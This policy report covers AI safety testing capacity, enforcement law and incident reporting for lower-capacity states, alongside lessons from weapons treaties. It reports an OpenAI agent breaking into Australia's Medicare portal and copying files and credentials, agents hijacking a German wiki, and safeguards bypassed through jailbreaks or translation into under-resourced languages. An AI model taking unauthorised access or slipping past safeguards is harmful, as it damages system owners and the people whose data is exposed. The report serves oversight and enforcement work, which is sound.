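States can share the work of testing AI systems. The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AISI, 2026), held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third (AISI, *International joint testing exercise*). The February exercise tested models as chatbots in different languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. The third exercise tested agents on hacking puzzles and on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information.

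| | Chatbot exercise | Agent exercise (fraud and leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions, many of them harmful | Carry out tasks with simulated software tools |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Test items per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Models tested | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed |
| Average share of acceptable responses | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between AI judges and people | Up to 19% | 15% to 41% |

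The agents' much lower scores can't be attributed to safety alone. In the agent exercise, a model could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. The exercises also used different models and topics.

In both exercises, Singapore's institute ran the main tests, while the others translated material and checked the answers in their own languages. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the hacking results. This division of labour is realistic because a country doesn't have to pay for the computers to contribute knowledge that the richer institutes lack.

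The evidence that safeguards are weaker in under-resourced languages (those with little text for training AI) is mixed. In the chatbot exercise, safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around them. At least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Kiswahili, but the same was true in Japanese and Korean, which are not under-resourced. Privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in other languages.

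The agent exercise found no consistent pattern across languages. It also showed that a model can appear safer because it is less capable. One model did better on private information in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The Canadian team that checked the Farsi results expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

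Automated checking works worst in some of the languages where help is scarcest. Testers often use a second AI model to grade thousands of responses. In the agent exercise, the model's grades differed from human grades most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they were too lenient in most languages. A common mistake in the chatbot exercise was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. A state therefore needs human reviewers who speak the language, even if a foreign institute does everything else.

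All these figures are rough. Most come from a single run per language, and in the agent exercise a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. The models were also smaller or older than the frontier systems that a red line would target.

Local-language tests also matter for the autonomous-cyberattack ban. If a model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili, an attacker anywhere can bypass them by translating a request into Kiswahili. Kenyan testers who found such a gap would help protect every country where the model is available.

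### What can be shared and what has to be local

Much of the software for testing AI systems is free. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes Moonshot and Anthropic publishes Petri, all of which automate parts of an evaluation. Richer states can also lend experts, pay for cloud computing and share full test reports.

Secret test sets are harder to share, because every copy increases the risk of a leak. One solution is to keep the questions in one place and test the models there. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST began a programme in which outside experts can submit a dataset and receive results for leading models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Nobody may use the data for training. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, but not yet dangerous capabilities. A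 similar service for red lines would let a ministry test frontier models on its own questions without owning the chips to run them, but the ministry would have to trust the host country with those questions.

Other parts of a test have to come from the country itself. When Canada's institute used machine translation to put test questions into Cantonese, the software repeatedly produced Mandarin. One question about violating the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poems also made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there. Scams also differ between countries, since they imitate local banks, officials and payment services. Testing whether an AI system could disrupt the national power grid requires engineers who know that grid, and a government would be unwise to give the details to foreign testers.

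Dias proposes five strategies for developing countries that want to check AI systems, based partly on interviews with 20 practitioners:

1. Decide what to check, starting from a national assessment of AI risks.
2. Choose methods that suit local needs and resources, such as tests, audits or certification.
3. Invest in training, computing power and long-term funding.
4. Set criteria through laws, guidelines or technical standards.
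5. Cooperate with richer countries, neighbours and international bodies.

These strategies concern trustworthy AI in general, so they need some adjustment for red lines. A treaty would settle much of what to check and by what criteria, so the state could concentrate on people, money and cooperation. Where testing is too difficult, Dias suggests starting with companies' procedures. An auditor who doesn't know how to run a test for autonomous attacks can still check whether a developer ran one and kept the records. But a company certified for good procedures might still have a model that can attack a network.

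### Test frontier models, or learn to judge other people's tests?

The main reason for a state to run its own tests is trust. If it relies on American or Chinese results, it depends on governments whose companies build the systems and which may prefer not to find a violation. Running tests also helps its staff learn to recognise bad ones.

Cost is a serious obstacle, though perhaps not the decisive one. Stanford University's HELM project, a broad assessment of 30 models, required about $38,000 in access fees and 19,500 hours of chip time, or a little over three months on eight chips. Testing agents takes more computing. The joint exercise used 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That allowed up to 3 billion tokens per model, about seven times what HELM used. Dias reports initial budgets for AI trust and safety of roughly $2 million in India and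 $7 million in Brazil, against $65 million for the British institute in 2025. India and Brazil could afford some tests but would struggle to pay for permanent teams with the security staff that dangerous tests require.

Getting privileged access is a bigger obstacle, because money alone cannot buy it. Most lower-capacity states would therefore do better to assess other institutes' evaluations and limit their own tests to local languages, local fraud and harmless practice tasks with open models.

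In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how outside testers should work inside AI companies. Its conditions and the lessons of the joint exercises suggest what a national authority should ask about any report it receives:

- Does the developer own the evaluator, do other business with it or pay it according to the result?
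- Did the evaluator control what it published, including disagreements with the company?
- Which version of the model did it test, with which filters, tools and budget?
- How many attempts did it make, and how uncertain is the result?
- Did anyone read the transcripts and check that the tasks were solvable?
- Could the model have seen the test before or recognised it?

A careful reader can find errors that the testers missed. One such error, in the joint exercise's report, can be found in an afternoon without any chips. The detailed results show that Model E got worse as the randomness setting rose while Model F did not, but the summary of key findings swaps the two models. Anyone who relied on the summary alone could choose the wrong settings for a model and test it badly.

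The authority should also ask for reports from at least two evaluators with different interests. If American and Chinese institutes both found that a model could not attack a network on its own, a third country would have good reason to believe them. Whether its courts could rely on those findings is a separate legal question.

A modified open-weight model found on a local server is a harder case, because foreign institutes may not have tested it. The local authority would have to secure a copy, record who had used the model and ask a better-equipped institute to run the dangerous tests in isolation. The copy would need as much protection in transit as any other potential weapon. A small team could practise these steps in advance with a harmless model.

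## What laws, authorities and reporting duties does enforcement need?

An official who finds a forbidden model on a local server can seize a copy only if a law lets her enter the building and demand the files. Without such powers, detecting a violation achieves very little, even in rich countries. The UK has a well-regarded AI testing institute, but its work depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that a parliamentary committee listed the lack of powers to access models and to halt unsafe development among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

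In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. But the federal police opened no investigation and said they had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

### What the law has to contain

A treaty can say what is forbidden, but a national law has to say who answers for it and what officials may do. It needs at least:

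- an offence that uses the treaty's threshold and covers systems a company runs only internally;
- a list of who may be liable, such as the developer, whoever runs the system, a data-centre owner who ignores its duties, and directors who knowingly allow a violation;
- registration of large clusters, and licences for developers or systems above a set level;
- a right for officials to enter sites without notice, copy records and question staff, and a duty on companies to keep those records;
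- emergency orders to stop a training run, disconnect a system or preserve evidence;
- penalties that range from daily fines to seizure of chips and prison;
- an appeal to a court;
- punishment for officials who leak trade secrets, and a rule that they read the most sensitive files on the company's premises;
- protection for staff who report violations, whatever confidentiality agreement they have signed.

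Emergency orders have to take effect before any appeal. A thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit in about 29 days, so if a court took two months to hear the company, the model would already exist. The law can protect the company by making the order lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends it.

The offence is harder to write because hacking laws are written for human hackers. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked about this. The difficulty is probably intent, since OpenAI says its model took actions the company did not intend.

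The government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm done by a model it developed.

A lower-capacity state would struggle to prove this. Its prosecutors would need an expert on reasonable safeguards and the company's internal records, and both would probably be abroad. Running an unregistered cluster, refusing entry to an inspector and reporting an incident late are much easier to prove. A charge of late reporting against OpenAI would have required little more than two dates, both of which the company acknowledges. A lower-capacity state should probably build its law around these simpler offences and keep the broad one for cases where another government supplies the evidence.

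### Powers in force in Europe and Vietnam

The EU's AI Act contains many of these powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include today's large language models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a banned use, such as social scoring, is 7% or €35 million.

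Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher cited in Bot Mutiny, thinks it is almost impossible to fine AI companies enough and wants their leaders to be criminally liable. Criminal liability would add little in a small state unless those leaders travelled there or their own country agreed to extradite them.

A state that copied the EU Act would also copy an important gap, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. OpenAI has described the model in the Medicare case as experimental and not intended for release, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The British committee wants safeguards to apply during development too, and a red line on development or behaviour would require that anyway.

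Vietnam seems to offer the closest example from a poorer country. The World Bank classed it as lower-middle-income when its parliament passed an AI law in December 2025. The law, in force since March 2026, requires companies to report serious incidents and lets authorities order them to suspend or withdraw a system. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a contact point in the country. But the law regulates AI products and sets no limit on training, so it would not enforce a development ban. It is also too new to show whether officials would use these powers against a large American or Chinese company.

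### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an internal model on research questions, including one about public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the model turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, copied internal files and unpublished statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

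The table draws on government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and on the dates in Stone's (2026) *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did | What the government knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Its agent entered the portal, but no one noticed | Its systems did not detect the breach |
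| 11 August | Found the breach in a review of past agent activity | Still unaware |
| 10 September | Emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs | Did not see the email until the next afternoon |
| 15 September | Had offered a briefing and evidence | Confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | Was in discussions with the agency | Told the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |

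The portal stayed online for 89 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not notice the break-in for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 30 days without telling the government. The government spent the last five days reading and checking the email.

A legal deadline would have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI said it spent validating the facts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that giving notice was better even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia already requires businesses to report ransomware incidents and payments under a 2024 law listed in the Department of Home Affairs' *Appendix B Status of Horizon 1 Initiatives*, but nobody had demanded a ransom in this case.

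OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Those reports go to European authorities. Under the same rule in Australia, the notice would have been due by 16 August, 25 days before it came. Under a 48-hour rule, it would have been due 28 days before it came.

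No reporting deadline could have shortened the other 54 days, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Shortening them would have required a duty to monitor agents while they are running. OpenAI has since introduced real-time monitoring, which Kwon said allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). At that speed, the Medicare notice would have arrived around 20 June. The evidence is the company's own account of a single case, but it suggests that live monitoring combined with a 48-hour deadline would have helped far more than a deadline alone.

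The duty also has to cover events that may not seem serious to those involved. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, rated the incident as low impact, so a rule limited to "serious" incidents might have missed it. In another case this year, OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had seen that incident as a research finding. A simple rule would require a report whenever an AI system accesses someone else's computer without authorisation, whether or not it causes harm.

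Early reports will contain mistakes, so the law should make companies correct them and keep the logs. In its first email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this reassurance. OpenAI's statement of 28 September, summarised by IT-Online, then listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

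Companies may report incidents sooner if regulators can't use the reports to punish them. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended such protection, while leaving regulators free to investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This could work badly in a lower-capacity state. Stone points out that AI companies hold almost all the evidence about such incidents, so a regulator with few investigators might never find anything it was allowed to use. Protecting only prompt, honest reports would be safer.

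Australia has not yet legislated, but a bill is due in parliament in 2027. In November the government announced that companies with frontier models would have to report incidents "rapidly" and allow independent evaluation, and that a new regulator would enforce these duties. The government has not settled the deadline, the penalties or which companies the rules will cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

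### The smallest authority that could work

Australia had plenty of specialists, but even after OpenAI's email arrived, no rule required anyone to pass it on to them. The agency checked the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it came in. The national signals agency heard about the breach on the sixth day. The AI Safety Institute heard on the tenth, after someone in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told it.

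A small state could avoid much of this with one office and a duty officer whom companies can reach at any hour. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to designate a national authority of this kind. For AI, the office could belong to an existing telecoms or data-protection regulator, as long as it is independent of the police and ministries it may have to investigate. The four or five people who would inspect a country's single large data centre could also work there.

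The office would depend on other bodies for most of its information and for any use of physical force. It would therefore need written agreements with them and a law that lets them share confidential records with it.

| Partner | Information it provides | Action it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Customs | Imports and re-exports of AI servers | Hold a shipment |
| Energy regulator | Large or unexplained electricity use | Order the utility to cut the supply |
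| Cyber-response team | Attacks, and warnings from developers | Disconnect and secure affected systems |
| Police | Tip-offs and evidence from searches | Search, seize and arrest |
| International body | Other states' warnings and test results | Send specialists, contact the developer's government |

Governments can do some of this at almost no cost. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* says the company may share information about security weaknesses with national cyber-response teams. A government can send the main developers its team's contact details without waiting for a treaty.

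The authority also needs its own deadlines, such as an hour to alert the cyber-response team and a day to inform the international body. Governments can be as reluctant as companies to publicise a breach. The security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent, and the government has released the recommendations of its review but not the findings. Public bodies also miss deadlines. Over seven years, Services Australia took at least 50 days to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of its 165 data breaches, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

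Both Australia and the British committee want a regulator separate from the institute that tests models. A small state can go further and leave the testing to foreign institutes, but its own officials should decide whether to issue an order or bring charges. Otherwise a foreign institute would in effect exercise the state's police powers.

### When the company and the evidence are abroad

Australia had some leverage over OpenAI because the company had roughly 75 employees there, according to a commercial directory that Stone cites. In many countries, a large AI developer has no office, staff or bank account. A court there could convict the company but have no way to collect the fine.

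One remedy is to make foreign providers appoint a local representative who accepts legal papers, keeps certain records and answers for missed deadlines. The EU generally requires this of foreign developers of general-purpose models. A representative is useful only if the company wants to stay in the market, and a financial deposit would strengthen the arrangement.

Governments can also set requirements through their own contracts, usually without a new statute. A guide on the Digital Regulation Platform gives the example of a local government with few resources that builds a multilingual chatbot on an OpenAI model. The contract for such a service could require the supplier to report incidents within 48 hours, preserve logs and provide copies of safety evaluations. Several ministries buying together would have more bargaining power. But these terms bind only companies that agree to the contract,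 so they may not cover a developer whose agent breaks into a government website.

Conditions on market access may also fail in smaller states. Australia plans to apply its rules to every frontier company that wants to operate there, but a company might leave a market much smaller than Australia's rather than open its models to inspection. Stone also points out that people who never use AI agents may still have to deal with the damage. The law should therefore cover any AI system that enters a computer in the country, wherever the developer is. This would give the country's courts jurisdiction, but the state would still need to obtain evidence.

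To get the evidence, prosecutors usually have to send a legal-assistance request to the developer's home country. Such requests often take months, and many treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both places. If Tanzania outlawed failure to prevent an AI attack and the United States did not, an American court might have no basis for helping. A red-lines treaty could solve this mismatch by requiring all parties to adopt the same offence. In the meantime, the authority should immediately ask the company to preserve its logs, before it routinely deletes them.

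Raw logs might be of little use to a lower-capacity state. The week before Kwon testified, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reported. At that rate, India's initial budget for AI trust and safety would last about four days. The law should require the company to search its own records and hand over a short account with the relevant extracts. A visiting specialist could then check these against the logs of the computer that the agent entered.

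Neighbouring countries could pool their markets and share a regulator, as EU members do. A regional AI regulator would have some precedent in eastern and southern Africa, where the trade bloc COMESA already has a commission that reviews mergers affecting several member states. The regulator could deal with foreign developers through a single representative, while each member kept the power to shut down a server on its own territory the same day.

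The Australian committee suggests letting companies that train models abroad satisfy its evaluation rules through the international network of AI safety institutes. A poorer state could accept the same evaluations, but it would need an agreement entitling it to the full reports.

An AI developer's home government has the most power over it. OpenAI says it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If one of them were a ministry in a small country and the notice came months late, that country could do little more than complain. A treaty could oblige the United States, China and other home states to make their developers notify any affected government within a fixed time, and to penalise those that don't.

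## What did assistance achieve in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons control?

The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons give nearly every country, including weak ones, some of the tasks that an AI red line would, such as keeping accounts, passing criminal law and reporting to other states. Help with these tasks has had uneven results. Almost every party to the chemical treaty has named an office to carry it out, but a third still lack the full set of laws. Nobody set up a comparison, so these records do not show what the countries would have done without help.

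### Nuclear accounts and lighter rules for small holders

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains that the state first uses a national accounting system to measure the material it receives, produces, ships or loses, and to compile a report. IAEA inspectors then check the report against what they find. A national chip register would work in the same order, with the state reporting its chips before foreign inspectors check the report.

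The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. It also offers peer reviews, training and advice to the national offices that account for nuclear material. According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the IAEA has begun a new round of its capacity-building programme with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. A list of courses and missions does not show whether a country's nuclear material accounts became more accurate.

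Equipment reduces the labour that inspections require. In 2021 inspectors verified about 27,900 seals on nuclear material and critical equipment, according to the IAEA. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, so nobody has to guard it. Inspectors could also seal server racks to show that nobody had removed any chips, but the seals would not reveal whether the chips had run a forbidden training job.

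Many countries have hardly any nuclear material, so full safeguards would waste their time and the inspectors'. Close to 100 states have therefore signed a small quantities protocol, which suspends some safeguards for a state that has minimal amounts of material and none of it in a nuclear facility (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*). The limits include one kilogram of plutonium, too little for a bomb. A ministry in a country without a reactor could skip most of the paperwork, while the IAEA concentrated on countries with reactors and enrichment plants.

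The original version of the protocol, from the 1970s, exempted states from too much. It suspended most inspections and did not require the state to send a first inventory, so the IAEA largely had to take the state's word that it qualified for the exemption. The IAEA's board approved a stricter text in 2005, but each state had to accept the change. In 2024 the IAEA could draw conclusions about compliance for 175 of the 190 states under safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 still had the original text.

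Lack of money or skill probably does not explain the delay, since a state can accept the revised text through an exchange of letters. Saudi Arabia kept the original text while building its first research reactor and gave it up only at the end of 2024. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still listed helping states to amend or cancel the original protocols among the agency's priorities. Adopting the revised text from the start is easier than switching later. The IAEA reported that Timor-Leste's first safeguards agreement, which took effect between mid-2024 and mid-2025, came with the revised text and an additional protocol that widens inspectors' access.

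An AI treaty could copy the lighter rules for states with no cluster above its limit. Such a state might send a one-page declaration each year, name a contact, announce any planned data centre and admit a visiting team. Inspectors should keep their right to visit, and the exemption should end automatically once the state passes the limit. Otherwise the treaty's staff could spend twenty years asking governments to give up an exemption they no longer qualify for.

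A small quantity is harder to define for AI, because better algorithms may make 16 H100s much more dangerous than they are now, while a kilogram of plutonium will still be too little for a bomb in 2045. AI chips are also ordinary commercial goods, and a company in an exempt country can rent them abroad. An AI exemption would need frequent review, and it should never excuse a state from having a criminal law that covers what its citizens do in other countries.

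### Chemical weapons laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each party to designate a national authority and to make the treaty's prohibitions criminal offences at home. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), tracks seven "initial measures" that even a country without a chemical industry needs:

- definitions;
- controls on listed chemicals;
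- prohibitions;
- penalties;
- application of the criminal law to citizens abroad;
- a legal basis for further regulations;
- a national authority.

By 31 July 2025, all 193 parties except Somalia had a national authority, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). But only 130 parties (67%) had laws covering all the initial measures.

| Region | Full legislation | Partial | None reported |
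|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 25 | 11 | 16 |
| Asia | 38 | 11 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 36 | 27 |

These are mostly governments' own reports. When a state doesn't reply, the OPCW generally keeps that state's earlier status. Only 9 of the 27 states in the last column replied in 2025.

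In October 2003, about a third of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had laws in all the key areas. That month the parties agreed on an action plan with a deadline of November 2005 and an offer of legal help. The share has roughly doubled since then, but the comparison is loose because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013. Under the new criteria, the number of parties with full legislation rose from 107 in 2013 to 130 in 2025, or about two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 would finish in the late 2050s.

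Much of the help goes into drafting laws. In the year to July 2025, OPCW staff reviewed legal texts from six states and held two forums where officials looked for gaps in their own laws. Yet 25 of the 27 states without legislation already had a draft. The OPCW lists other reasons for delay, including more urgent business, elections, disagreement between ministries and frequent staff changes. Only a few countries say they lack the expertise to write the law. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped their drafts and are starting again. Some countries that are not poor, including Iceland, Andorra and San Marino, also have gaps in their laws.

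So a model AI law would probably remove only a small part of the delay. It might be more useful to pay for an official who stays in the ministry for several years and can brief the new minister after each election. The OPCW does a little of this political work. It hosted four decision-makers from one country to persuade them that the law mattered, and advised them on promoting their bill.

A state can also pass its law in stages. Although only 130 parties have the full set of measures, 150 have penalties for all the treaty's main prohibitions. A parliament could likewise ban a form of AI in a short criminal statute and add the chip register later. Until then, a prosecutor could at least charge someone whom another state had caught.

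The data-centre hubs of Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates all have full chemical legislation. They can evidently write technical treaty law, so the gaps in Malaysia's oversight of data centres probably have more to do with priorities than with drafting skill. Kenya and Tanzania are among the 27 states that have reported no chemical law, even though Kenya has helped to test AI agents with the international network of institutes.

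Keeping laws up to date has been harder than passing them. In November 2019 the parties changed the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change became binding on all of them in June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties (43%) had implemented it domestically or did not need to act. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 either had not adopted it or had not told the OPCW.

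Any AI ban with movable thresholds could face the same problem. Few parliaments could keep up with the MIRI draft's emergency changes, which take effect immediately and last thirty days. A national law can avoid the problem by referring to the treaty's current limits instead of copying the numbers. Some chemical laws refer directly to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but some constitutions may not allow a foreign body to change what counts as a crime.

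The treaty removed much of the known danger despite the gaps in national law, because international inspectors could work where the weapons were. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. No more than 18 countries had destroyed or converted a total of 97 production facilities. Large AI clusters are also in relatively few countries, so inspectors could start there without waiting for 190 parliaments to pass laws. But a demolished weapons plant needs few further visits, while AI chips would stay in use for legal work and need checking for as long as the ban lasted.

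### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 parties and no organisation to enforce it. A support unit in Geneva arranges meetings, collects reports and runs a database of assistance requests and offers. The parties decided in 2022 to enlarge the unit from three employees to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

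Each party is supposed to send the unit an annual report on matters such as its laboratories, disease outbreaks, laws and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted for any one year was 113, from 60% of the parties. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* notes that the reports are not legally binding, that fewer than half the parties sent one in any year before 2021, and that nobody is formally responsible for compiling or summarising the data. A ministry that spends weeks on its report therefore gets little in return, and a false report could easily go unnoticed.

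Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges parties to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology, but without a protocol or an institution behind it, each state decides for itself what that means (*BWC Article X*, 2025). Outside donors pay for much of the training. The EU funded a workshop in Qatar in 2024 for the officials responsible for the treaty in the Middle East and North Africa. Another group of donors is funding a four-year project in Africa, which held national workshops in Mauritania, Tunisia and Comoros in 2025. These events cover useful basics, such as drafting legislation and filling in the annual report, but whether the work continues depends on the donors.

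Attempts to build something stronger have stalled. In 2022 the parties set up a working group on seven topics, including assistance and verification, and urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 discussed only procedure. CBW Events, which reports on these meetings, noted that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia's position in the dispute. CBW Events (2026) lists the same seven topics for the working group, which had another session scheduled for August 2026. The group's report needs consensus, so a single government can hold up help for everyone else. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by making assistance a duty from the first day, with no further vote required.

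The worst known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention was by the Soviet Union, one of its original sponsors, which ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining. The violation did not stem from a lack of capacity, and training officials in countries such as Tunisia could not have exposed it.

A ban on AI behaviour or use would share many of the biological treaty's difficulties, since small teams can work with ordinary equipment and the same technique can serve a legal or a forbidden purpose. A ban on large training runs would resemble the treaty less, because inspectors can count chips and there is no equivalent in biology.

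### Matching requests with donors

Some states never joined these treaties, and the treaties mainly concern what governments do. The UN Security Council therefore adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, which binds all UN members to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It requires them to pass laws, control exports and secure dangerous materials, but does not call for sanctions, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains.

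The duty alone did not make every state act. Seven years later, 24 states had still not sent the Council's committee a first report, according to the Arms Control Association, and most states had taken no action on at least some of their obligations.

The resolution recognises that states may need help. A government can send a request to the committee, which looks for a donor offering suitable help. UNICRI (2024), the UN's crime and justice research institute, lists categories of assistance that include securing materials, protecting sites, policing borders and controlling exports.

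It is unclear how many requests have led to help, but the signs are poor. According to its chair's statement to the United Nations, the committee received six new requests in 2020 and four in 2021, from Botswana, Sierra Leone, Tajikistan and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2021 that formal requests were going unmatched even though donors offered hundreds of activities. Its *Assistance Support Initiative*, which grew out of this problem, provides a database of available programmes.

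One cause is vague requests. According to the Stimson Center, the committee has found that many governments make only general statements of need. Donors can do little with a request for "better border control", but they can price a request for two scanners and a course for twelve customs officers. National action plans are meant to make needs more specific, but the committee's chair told the United Nations that only 38 states had submitted one by November 2022. The Stimson Center also noted that donors and recipients had no single forum and no central list of offers. Its 2024 paper *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* offers little hope of even modest improvements, given the tensions between states.

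An AI regime could borrow the universal duty if none of the Security Council's five permanent members vetoed it. The matching system is a poor model, and the MIRI draft offers even less, since it only allows a country to seek outside help. A better system would start from a list of standard jobs, each with a named provider and a date. The first chip count at a 20-megawatt site, for example, would take four people about a week, and a job that specific is easier to plan than "AI capacity". However, governments employ many of the customs and nuclear experts they lend, while much of the expertise on advanced AI is in private companies, some of which would be under inspection.

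### Can assistance spread dangerous skills?

Help with a dangerous technology can also make it easier to misuse. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India then used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined whether such cases form a pattern. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and used statistical models to relate them to later weapons programmes. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects provide equipment and trained scientists that a weapons programme can use, which makes a bomb look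 more attainable.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) is closer to treaty assistance because it studies the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, which supports peaceful uses of nuclear technology, from cancer treatment to power generation. Brown and Kaplow looked separately at projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that turn uranium into reactor fuel and handle it after use. They found that states receiving this help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

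Other scholars see a narrower risk or doubt the general pattern. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) finds the danger in "sensitive" assistance, such as help with bomb designs or with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) concludes that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons. Miller agrees that the programmes increase technical ability, but argues that they also make secret weapons work easier to detect and expose the country to more costly sanctions.

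It is hard to tell whether nuclear aid leads to weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change the statistics. The finding on fuel-cycle help is more convincing than a warning against all nuclear assistance, because some fuel-cycle plants and skills can also produce material for a bomb.

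These studies are about helping countries build and use nuclear technology. Assistance with an AI red line would carry much less risk, because it would mostly teach officials to count chips, read records and prosecute offenders. Some other forms of AI assistance are more like fuel-cycle projects.

| AI assistance | Possible misuse | Risk | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting, customs training, chip registers | Learning what inspectors tend to miss | Low | Keep inspection targets and detection limits secret |
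| Training in how to read test reports | Copying a successful attack from a report | Low | Remove working attack methods |
| Chips for testing or for checking declared work | Training a forbidden model | Grows with the number of chips | Lend computing time and keep logs |
| Training in dangerous-capability tests | Getting a model to carry out attacks | High | Leave these tests to a few secure institutes |
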